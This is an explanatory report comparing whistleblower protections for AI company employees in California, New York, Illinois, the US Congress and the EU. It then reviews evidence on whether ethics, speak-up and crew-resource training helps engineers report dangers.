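Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the new protection to employees in safety roles. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough for the protection to apply.

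Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

But SB 53 already limits who can receive a report, and it exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. These rules protect secrets fairly well, whoever makes the report. Excluding contractors adds little protection for secrets and leaves out many of the people companies hire to look for dangers.

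Under SB 53, a covered employee can report that the company's activities "pose" a danger, which includes harm that has not happened yet. The newspaper was therefore wrong to criticize the law for protecting most warnings only after somebody has been hurt. The definition of a critical safety incident does mostly involve actual harm, but it determines which employees the law covers.

Parts of the law also improved during drafting. The final version lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, and it added contracts to the ban on rules and policies that prevent whistleblowing. Including contracts matters because the industry has used exit agreements to silence people.

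### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has a broader standard than California's. It protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is legal and only one person is at risk. It also covers former employees and self-employed contractors. Whistleblowers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, although there are exceptions for emergencies and for people who expect the employer to destroy evidence.

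New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers from January 2027, relies on this existing law to protect their employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. As a result, AI staff in New York are better protected than those in California.

Illinois also protects employees who report dangers that break no law. Under its general Whistleblower Act, an employee needs only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The state's new law on frontier AI, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and will add requirements whose violations employees can report under the general act.

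The general whistleblower laws of California and New York apply mainly to people who work in those states, so an engineer in San Francisco cannot choose New York's law just because it is better.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would remove these differences between states. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced one with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is numbered S.1792, and its companion in the House is H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

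- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security; or
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to a federal court if there was no decision after 180 days. The bill adopts the aviation law's burdens of proof, so the employee would have to meet only the contributing-factor test. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights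 or force the employee into arbitration first.

By early June 2026, the Senate had done nothing with the bill except send it to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026) reported on 12 November that Democrats were still trying to change another part of the defence bill. The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December. If they are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

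Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A general law such as section 1102.5 would be less likely to be overridden than SB 53, but the draft could still suspend AI-specific rules whose violations employees can now report.

In July 2026 AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, proposed amendments to S.1792, a bill both groups support. The most important amendment would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues argue that these words would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a committee meeting, and say it had acted appropriately. The federal law for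 government employees has no such condition.

The amendments would also extend the bill to outside evaluators. The bill currently defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, so an evaluator from a nonprofit who tests a model under an unpaid agreement would have no claim against the developer. The METR staff now working inside AI companies could be in this position.

Several other proposals respond to pressures that are unusually strong at AI companies:

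| Problem | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| Employees may lose shares as well as wages | Include equity in double back pay |
| A dismissed employee may have to leave the country | Treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and allow the person to stay and work while a complaint is pending |
| Confidentiality agreements frighten people who have not yet reported | Ban agreements that could discourage a protected report, even if the company never enforces them |
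| It is hard to prove why a company fired someone | Presume retaliation if the company acts within 90 days of a report, unless it proves otherwise |
| Rich companies can afford to pay compensation | Allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue |

The equity amendment could matter more than the doubling of back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, doubling it would give an engineer only about what they would have earned anyway. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% of revenue would be $50 million, 5,000 times California's maximum.

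The two groups also want to protect disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. No American law protects such disclosures for private-sector employees in general, and the campaigners seem divided. In a guide to best practice published the same month, Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the amendments, recommended against protecting public disclosures in American laws because it would be unprecedented. Leaving out this protection makes the bill easier to pass, but an employee whose regulator ignores a grave warning would have to stay silent or go public without the law's protection.

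### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, transport, the environment and data protection. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, unpaid trainees, board members and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of the report.

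Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel, but a whistleblower may go straight to an authority. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive protects disclosures to the public if official channels have not produced appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

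The whistleblower's burden of proof is lighter than in the United States. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had another, justified reason.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards. But during the tool's first eight months, people who reported a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection unless the breach also fell under another law the directive covered.

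The directive still covers only breaches of EU law. This limits it less than a similar rule would in America, because the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A danger that breaks no American law may therefore be evidence that a developer has breached its duties under the Act. A researcher in San Francisco can report such a danger through the AI Office's tool, but a European court would find it hard to protect the researcher's job in California.

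### One danger, three people

Suppose a large AI developer in California finds that its new model could help someone release a virus that would kill thousands, but plans to release the model anyway. The company has broken no law, because it has described the risk honestly and followed its published safety framework. Three people object: an employee whose job is to assess catastrophic risks, an engineer who makes the model run faster and has seen the test results, and a self-employed tester hired for two months. Each tells a manager and then an authority that the relevant law allows, and the company ends their work because they spoke up.

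The table shows who would have protection. The rows for New York, Illinois and the EU assume that all three worked there instead.

| Law | Risk assessor | Ordinary engineer | Outside contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Only if the law treats them as an employee |
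| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | If the company's response was inadequate | If the company's response was inadequate | If the company's response was inadequate |
| EU directive and Article 87 | If the danger also involves a breach of EU law | If the danger also involves a breach of EU law | If the danger also involves a breach of EU law |

If the company had falsely announced that the model passed its tests, it would have violated SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect the engineer as well as the risk assessor. The contractor would still have no protection under either California law. If the model had given expert help with conventional explosives instead of a virus, even the risk assessor would probably lose SB 53's protection, because its list does not include conventional weapons.

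An engineer in California who is worried about a danger that isn't itself illegal should therefore ask a lawyer whether the company has also broken a rule, perhaps by departing from its own framework. A violation may be easier to prove than the danger, but the report may then focus on a paperwork breach when the engineer's real concern is that people could die.

### Paying whistleblowers

Compensation for retaliation at best restores what a whistleblower has lost, but some American programmes also pay for useful information. Under the SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, a person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10–30% of the money collected in a case with more than $1 million in sanctions. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous by submitting the information through a lawyer, and people outside the company can also qualify. The largest award announced so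 far was $279 million, in 2023.

Most people who send tips get nothing. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 individuals. Most of these awards were for earlier tips, because cases take years.

There is some evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In their study of large corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the number of cases was small and health care differs from other industries in other ways.

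Rewards can work for engineering as well as finance. A 2015 law lets the US road safety regulator pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, reported that the company was not dealing properly with an engine defect, and Hyundai fired him that year. In 2021 he received the regulator's first award, more than $24 million.

Employees of AI companies can already seek an SEC award for reporting that their company broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its technology. The federal AI bill would not add any rewards. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Congress usually creates rewards only as part of broader standards for an industry, and it has not passed such standards for AI.

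The case for adding rewards is strongest for people with a lot to lose, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares. A reward could also replace income lost during the years when a whistleblower cannot find work in a small industry.

One argument against rewards is that they attract false or trivial reports, which investigators must sort through. They may also tempt an employee to let a problem grow until the fine is larger, or to bypass a manager who could have fixed it that day. The SEC reduces the temptation to bypass managers by counting internal reporting in an employee's favour when it sets an award. Delay is a more serious problem in AI safety than in accounting because deaths, unlike investors' losses, cannot be reversed. Rewards also make it easier for employers to question a whistleblower's motives.

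A more basic problem is that a reward based on a fine pays nothing when there is no fine. California's older law leaves out reports of dangers that break no law, and a company would pay no penalty for those. Even when a developer violates SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, well below what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Rewards like the SEC's would make sense for AI only if penalties were much larger.

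Congress could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning that leads a regulator to act, whether or not anyone has broken the law. An agency would need the expertise to decide which warnings deserved payment and the power to act on them. LawAI points out that no federal authority has yet established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 describes.

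## Whether training can make people more willing to speak up

Laws against retaliation mostly help engineers who have already reported something. Universities and employers also try to prepare engineers beforehand, by teaching them to recognise a danger and, less often, by having them practise speaking up about it.

### What engineering ethics courses teach

ABET, the body that accredits American engineering degrees, gave ethics more weight in its requirements in 2000. According to Sukel, it lets each university decide how to teach the subject. Some send students to a philosophy department, some run their own engineering ethics course, and others add ethics to technical classes.

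Ethics courses vary less in content than in format. *Engineering Student’s Ethical Awareness and Behavior* (Bairaktarova and Woodcock, 2016) lists professional codes, some moral theory and case studies, which are the most common method. A class might read about a disaster, compare the engineers' conduct with a code and discuss what they should have done. But the students are judging other people's decisions without facing a boss or deadline themselves. Many technical courses don't grade the ethics part, so students may take it less seriously.

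Researchers often evaluate these courses by measuring moral reasoning. In the Defining Issues Test, students read invented dilemmas and rank the considerations that matter most. They score higher if they favour general principles over self-interest or obedience to rules. The test measures only moral judgement. James Rest, the psychologist who devised it, thought that moral behaviour also required noticing the problem, caring about it more than about competing aims, and having the courage and skill to act.

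Better moral judgement does not reliably lead to better conduct. Bairaktarova and Woodcock describe a study in which people who scored high on moral judgement cheated less, but still cheated when the temptation was strong enough. Clancy and Zhu (2023), in *Why Should Ethical Behaviors Be the Ultimate Goal of Engineering Ethics Education?*, point out that professional ethicists ought to be the best at moral reasoning, yet researchers have found no sign that they behave better than other people. They also cite a study in which engineering students' reasoning improved over two years, but the students also admitted to more dishonesty.

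Few courses have tried to teach the courage and skill to act. A mid-career mechanical engineer complained to Sukel that "Plato doesn't tell you how to escalate an issue". Joseph Herkert told Sukel about a review of 26 ethics interventions in engineering programmes, only seven of which (27%) had a goal of "ethical courage, confidence, or commitment". The review covered articles published from 2000 to 2015, so newer courses may do better.

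### Does an engineering degree reduce concern for the public?

The sociologist Erin Cech found that engineering students may become less concerned about the public as they study. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she followed 326 students at four Massachusetts institutions. *Trained to Disengage*, her earlier paper from the same project, names them as MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Students rated how important it was to them to help people in need, promote racial understanding, be active in their community and improve society. On a four-point scale, their average rating fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth. The average would fall by the same amount if one student in five lowered every answer by a point and the rest changed nothing.

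Cech told NSPE that "this is not a case of cold-hearted people". She partly blames a belief within engineering that technical work can and should be kept apart from culture and politics. A student who absorbs this belief may see questions about who could be harmed as a distraction from the real work.

A later study did not find this decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, asked almost the same four questions at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. Among 278 students who started in 2015, the average score was 2.97 in the first year and 2.95 in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students also became more likely to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

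Both studies could be right about their own students. They covered different universities, and Howland and colleagues suggest that the 2016 election and national arguments about race may have kept social questions on students' minds. Neither study's figures include students of other subjects, so the decline Cech found could also be part of growing older. The two studies therefore don't justify saying that engineering degrees in general make students care less. Howland and colleagues did find that students' knowledge of ethics barely improved, from 5.6 correct answers out of eight to 5.9 after almost four years.

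### Engineers who remembered their training

Cech then worked with Cynthia Finelli, a professor of engineering education at the University of Michigan, to find out whether training has effects that last into a career. For their 2022 paper, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning*, they surveyed 120 employed American engineers. About a third remembered being taught about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates. Only 19%, or about 23 people, remembered being taught to be mindful of public welfare.

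The engineers imagined that they were working on a phone camera and that only they had discovered their boss was falsifying data. In four randomly assigned versions, the false data concerned toxic materials, how well the camera recognised dark skin, compliance with disability law, or the number of sexual harassment reports in the division. The engineers then rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how much lower the ratings were among those who remembered each kind of training, after adjusting for differences such as sex, race and years since graduation.

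| Statement | Ethical responsibilities | Public welfare | Consequences for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| Colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

\* Statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

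Engineers who remembered training were clearly more likely to see the falsified data as their concern. The evidence that they were more comfortable reporting it is much weaker, since none of those differences was statistically significant. The subject of the false data mattered more than the training. Engineers who read the harassment version rated reporting almost a point further outside their comfort zone than those who read the toxic materials version.

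Training may not have caused even the clear result. The engineers had finished their highest degree nine years earlier on average, and someone who cares about public welfare is probably more likely to remember a lecture on it. Cech and Finelli recruited the engineers through Mechanical Turk, an online piecework site, and warn that the sample does not represent American engineers. The survey also measured how comfortable they would feel making a hypothetical report, so it cannot show whether anyone would have made a real one.

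### A course on how to intervene

Cech called the decline she had found "the opposite of what we would want" in *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* (Notre Dame Center for Social Concerns, 2021). She and Finelli designed a course that teaches students what to do about a danger as well as why they should care. *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes the course's first run, at Michigan in autumn 2024.

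The class met for two hours a week for seven weeks. Students compared the IEEE's code of ethics with statements from companies such as Google and Palantir, and discussed what stops engineers from acting. They then learned ways to intervene, from telling a supervisor to contacting a hotline, a regulator or a journalist. Each student wrote a newspaper opinion piece of about 750 words on a technology that worried them. The session on whistleblowing covered the risks and legal protections for engineers in different kinds of job. Students also read about real whistleblowers, including one at Hyundai, and planned in groups how they would report several invented examples of wrongdoing.

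Sixteen students completed surveys on the first and last days. By the end they were significantly more worried about how technology affects Americans' privacy and security. They also agreed more strongly that they wanted a career that helps people, but with so few students that change could easily be chance. Cech and Finelli give no before-and-after scores for knowledge of how to intervene, only anonymous comments such as "Now I know how to 'be' a whistleblower".

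The course had no comparison group, and its teachers evaluated it themselves. Students had also chosen to take it. Cech and Finelli argue that this may have made the gains look smaller, because keen students had less room to improve, but keen students may also learn more. One student wrote that before the course they might not have acted on their responsibilities but now would, a kind of prediction that proved unreliable in the Dutch laboratory experiment. The practical knowledge from the course may be more valuable than students' stated intentions. In the survey of federal employees, people who understood the bodies that handle reports were somewhat more likely to have made one.

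### Learning from a mock press conference

A role-play can show students how they behave under pressure, which a discussion cannot. In a graduate course at Virginia Tech, students play officials of the agencies responsible for Washington's drinking water in 2004, just after the public learned that the water contained dangerous amounts of lead. The instructors play residents and politicians and ask them the questions from the real press conference. Afterwards, the students watch recordings of the real officials. They are often surprised to find that they too misled the public, and that they protected other agencies, hoping to be protected in return.

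Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, surveyed 65 people who had taken the ethics course and 68 from the same graduate programme who had not. Sixty percent of those who took the course named the press conference assignment as one of the two most meaningful, although it took only three to five hours, compared with about 40 for the final project. Those who took the course also credited it with preparing them to face wrongdoing more than the others credited their whole graduate programme.

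However, 35% of those who had taken the course admitted to knowingly behaving unethically at some point, compared with 13% of the others. The course may have made them more honest about small lapses, or it may have made misconduct seem normal. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Students had also chosen to take the course, and nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. Edwards helped create the course, and Mazzola was one of the former students who answered the survey.

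### Giving Voice to Values

Mary Gentile, who teaches business ethics, built a method called "Giving Voice to Values" (GVV) around practising what to say. The Aspen Institute and the Yale School of Management launched it, and it is now based at the University of Virginia. Teachers and trainers have used it in more than fifty countries, according to Compliance Week (2026).

Darden School of Business' *IBIS Initiatives* explains that Giving Voice to Values (GVV) is "not about persuading people to be more ethical". GVV assumes that most people already want to act on their values but doubt that they can do it successfully. A GVV class therefore spends little time on whether an engineer should sign a false report and much more on how to refuse.

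Glube and Wongsuwan used the method to teach college students about cheating (*Gentile's Giving Voice to Values as a Tool for Teaching Academic Integrity*, 2024). Groups of four worked through a thought experiment, clarified their values, made a plan for acting on a decision, and wrote down what they would say, which Gentile calls pre-scripting. Participants then say the words aloud to classmates, who coach them. Gentile reasons that people are more likely to say words they have already heard themselves say (Ethics Unwrapped, *Pillar 6 Voice*). In the Online Ethics Center's version, learners also identify what makes it easier or harder for them to speak, so that they can choose an approach that suits them. For example, a quiet engineer might do better writing a memo than arguing in a meeting.

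Accounting students at two universities said they were more confident and more likely to act after practising with Giving Voice to Values (GVV) cases than before. This is a change in stated intentions, and the students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

GVV's starting point suits warnings about clear wrongdoing, such as falsifying a brake test, better than warnings about suspected dangers. An engineer who suspects that a new design is dangerous may be mistaken, and rehearsing a speech could make them more confident without making them more accurate. They should ask a knowledgeable colleague to look for errors in the argument before practising how to deliver it.

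### Civil courage training

Psychologists in Germany and Switzerland have developed similar training for the general public, including programmes at the universities of Göttingen and Zurich. This *Zivilcourage* (civil courage) training prepares people to step in when, for example, one tram passenger is shouting racist insults at another.

Participants act out such scenes and practise small, safe steps, such as calling the police, sitting down beside the victim without confronting the attacker, or asking a particular passenger for help. Saying "you in the red jacket, please call the driver" makes one person responsible, which counters bystanders' tendency to leave action to each other.

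Some courses also have participants make if-then plans, such as "if someone is being insulted, then I will go and stand next to them". The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found that they helped people considerably in reaching their goals. But many of the goals were personal, such as exercising more, and pursuing them didn't carry the risk of being fired that speaking up at work can carry.

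Evaluations of civil courage courses have relied mainly on questionnaires about knowledge, confidence and intentions, because researchers can't easily test how each participant would respond to a real incident months later. An engineer who speaks up also faces a different kind of risk from a passenger who confronts a bully on a tram, because the engineer has to keep working with the same manager afterwards.

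### Cockpits and operating theatres

Airlines have trained people to speak up for longer than most employers. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low, but nobody insisted on landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United introduced a new kind of crew training in 1981, and other airlines adopted it as crew resource management.

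Flight crews handle an emergency in a simulator and then discuss how they worked together. Junior members practise raising a concern in stages, starting with a question and moving to a plain demand if the captain does not respond. Captains practise asking for objections and answering them.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and often behaved better in simulators, but the evidence was unclear on whether it made flying safer. Crashes are too rare to compare easily, and airlines were improving their aircraft and procedures at the same time. The training has not ended silence. In a 2012 survey by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote, more than 1,700 crew members at a European airline reported having stayed silent in about half of the situations where they could have spoken up.

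Hospitals borrowed these methods. Nurses and doctors practise set phrases, or use the "two-challenge rule", under which someone whose concern goes unanswered repeats it, then goes to a more senior person. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a review that found assertiveness training effective for nurses and trainee doctors, although no study had tested whether patients did better as a result. Another review on PSNet found that training for nurses made a significant difference only if it had a clear structure, several teaching methods and enough time.

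Broader reviews are less encouraging. Jones (2021) examined 34 studies of efforts to get health care staff to speak up, most of which had inconclusive results. PSNet's *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* reports that success depended largely on hierarchy, relations between professions, and whether staff felt safe to speak. Scripts may also need to suit the culture. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review in which nurses in East Asia preferred formal reporting systems to confronting a colleague.

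Two randomised trials show why it matters whether researchers measure intentions or behaviour. In a Swiss trial described in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, 54 operating theatre staff trained in a simulation and 31 watched a video. The simulation group said they were more willing to speak up, but neither group came to feel significantly safer about doing so. Daniel Raemer and colleagues measured behaviour in a trial they reported in 2016. They gave some practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, before all of them took part in a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had attended the workshop did not challenge the decisions significantly more often than the others.

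Other simulations have had better results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, includes a study in which trained interns asked more questions and asserted themselves more often than untrained ones. Rehearsal can therefore change behaviour in a simulator, but it doesn't always, and there is little evidence about its effect on behaviour in everyday work.

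### Refusing to approve an unfinished test

Young engineers can face this kind of pressure in their first job. *Integrating Real-World Ethical Dilemmas into Engineering Education* (Agha, Atadero and Hedayati Mehdiabadi, 2026) describes an engineer who was sent at 22 to install equipment worth $15 million. He had helped design some of the parts and knew they did not quite meet the specification. The company told him his signature would not be on the approval, but he felt forced to go along with it and was afraid of losing his job.

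Suppose a test plan for a new train requires 60 emergency stops at −20°C. After 25 stops, all successful, the cold chamber breaks down. The train is due for delivery on Monday, and on Friday morning the project manager asks the test engineer to sign a certificate saying the test is complete.

The engineer could open with "I can't sign this as complete, but I can sign a report of what we did. How can we get the other 35 stops done?" This gives the manager something to agree to. Gentile has found that people tend to defend misconduct in a few familiar ways, by claiming that it is normal, trivial, someone else's responsibility or a matter of loyalty. The engineer can prepare an answer to each.

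| Likely excuse | Prepared answer |
|---|---|
| "All 25 stops worked. The rest are a formality." | "If the brakes failed one time in 20, we'd still have a 28% chance of 25 good stops in a row. With 60 stops, it's only 5%." |
| "Everyone signs first and finishes later." | "Then let's write on the certificate that we've done 25 of 60, and give a date for the rest." |
| "The customer will run its own checks." | "The customer will read my signature as proof that we ran ours." |
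| "You're letting the team down." | "I'd be letting them down if a train overran a platform and we had to explain this certificate. I'll come in this weekend to help finish." |

A colleague should play the manager in rehearsal, interrupting and getting annoyed, because practicing with a calm partner makes the real meeting harder. The engineer should also decide in advance what would justify signing. If the manager can show that the approved plan now requires only 25 stops and that a brake specialist agreed to the change, continuing to refuse would be stubborn.

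Before the meeting, the engineer can look for allies. The technician who ran the chamber can confirm the number of stops, another brake engineer can check the calculation, and the quality manager may have the authority to hold the certificate. It would help most if one of them came to the meeting and openly refused to sign too. In the Palermo experiment, students were far more likely to refuse when they sat with others who openly refused.

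If the manager still insists, the engineer should decline to sign and send an email the same day: "The cold brake test stopped after 25 of 60 stops, so I have not approved it. I recommend that the train carry no passengers until we finish. Who will make the decision, and when?" The engineer should then go to the head of engineering or safety before Monday. If someone else signs a false certificate and the company delivers the train, the engineer should speak to a lawyer and the rail safety regulator.

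Agha and colleagues suggest similar steps for the 22-year-old, such as asking a senior engineer to come to the site and make the final decision. They also advise keeping personal copies of all correspondence and technical documents, which is risky because such copying can be a reason for dismissal. It is safer to keep dated notes in the company's own system and ask a lawyer what else to keep.

### Training the people who hear the warning

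This preparation falls to the person with the least power, not to the manager who created the problem by asking for a false signature. Like praise for courage, training can also let a company blame an engineer who gives in. Discussing another case, about favouritism in project assignments, Agha and colleagues warn against relying only on individuals with little power to resist an unfair system. Qin Zhu, who teaches engineering ethics, told Sukel that it is an "illusion" to treat engineers as if they decided independently of everyone else in the organisation.

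Training can also target managers. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* examined discussions after a simulation in which staff from different professions planned a patient's discharge. Whether a warning got through depended on how both the speaker and the listener behaved. The paper recommends training speakers and listeners equally, and having listeners practise controlling their emotions and understanding a concern before they reply or try to fix it.

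The train company's project manager could rehearse the same Friday meeting. The manager would practise repeating the concern back accurately, asking what evidence is missing, thanking the engineer, and saying who will decide and when. The hardest part may be not asking "Why are you only telling me now?", because people who are asked that learn to say nothing next time. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions* includes a hospital programme that trained managers and staff of a 60-bed unit together, but for only 45 minutes.

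Employees may learn more from a senior manager's public actions than from a course. When Alan Mulally took over Ford, people did not bring bad news to meetings. Sukel reports that Mulally applauded a group who did, and that others then began to feel able to discuss problems.

There is some experimental evidence that a change in managers' behaviour can last. Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned leaders either to ask their teams for criticism or to share criticism they had received. A year later, only the teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt safer speaking up than teams whose leaders had done neither. The researchers measured how people felt, so it is uncertain whether those teams also reported more problems.

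Teaching managers to listen won't remove their reasons to ignore a warning, such as a bonus for delivering on time. Companies should also change the bonus, or have someone who isn't responsible for the deadline decide what to do about an incomplete safety test.

### What a convincing trial would measure

Clancy and Zhu describe an ideal study that would teach ethics to one group of engineers but not another, and follow both throughout their careers. They recognise that this would be enormously expensive and that denying anyone ethics education would be ethically questionable. A shorter trial could avoid the second problem by giving the comparison group an ordinary ethics course. *Developing Ethical Confidence* made this comparison with accounting students, teaching GVV to one cohort and traditional ethics to another across four classes, then recording how they responded to an ethical challenge.

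Researchers could randomly assign whole engineering teams to an ordinary course, to rehearsal for engineers only, or to rehearsal for engineers and their managers. Assigning teams rather than individuals makes sense because a trained engineer may influence untrained colleagues. Comparing the last two groups would show how much difference it makes to train managers too.

The main outcome should be whether people report a danger when they meet one. Real dangers are too rare and too varied for a fair comparison, so researchers could plant faults, such as a missing result in a test report or a line of code that turns off an alarm. Staff would agree in advance to the exercises without knowing when they would happen, and a supervisor outside the team would make sure that no planted fault reached a customer. Researchers would then know how many planted faults there were to find. Without that number,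 counting reports would be misleading, because a team that reports little might be frightened or might have few problems.

Researchers should also record how quickly people spoke up, what the manager did, and whether those who spoke up later got worse reviews or duller work. They would need to count false alarms too, because managers would soon stop listening if training made engineers object to everything. Questionnaires could help explain the results. Kim and McOwen (2026), in *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure*, tested eight questions on 515 practising engineers, asking how far they see ethical responsibility as part of who they are. A change in those answers could not replace evidence about what people did.

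The trial would have to be much larger than a university class. Suppose 30% of engineers would normally report a planted fault and training raised this to 45%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 160 engineers in each group, and more if members of the same team tended to behave alike. They should then repeat the exercise a year later, when the engineers have forgotten some of what they rehearsed and may have new managers who never took the course.
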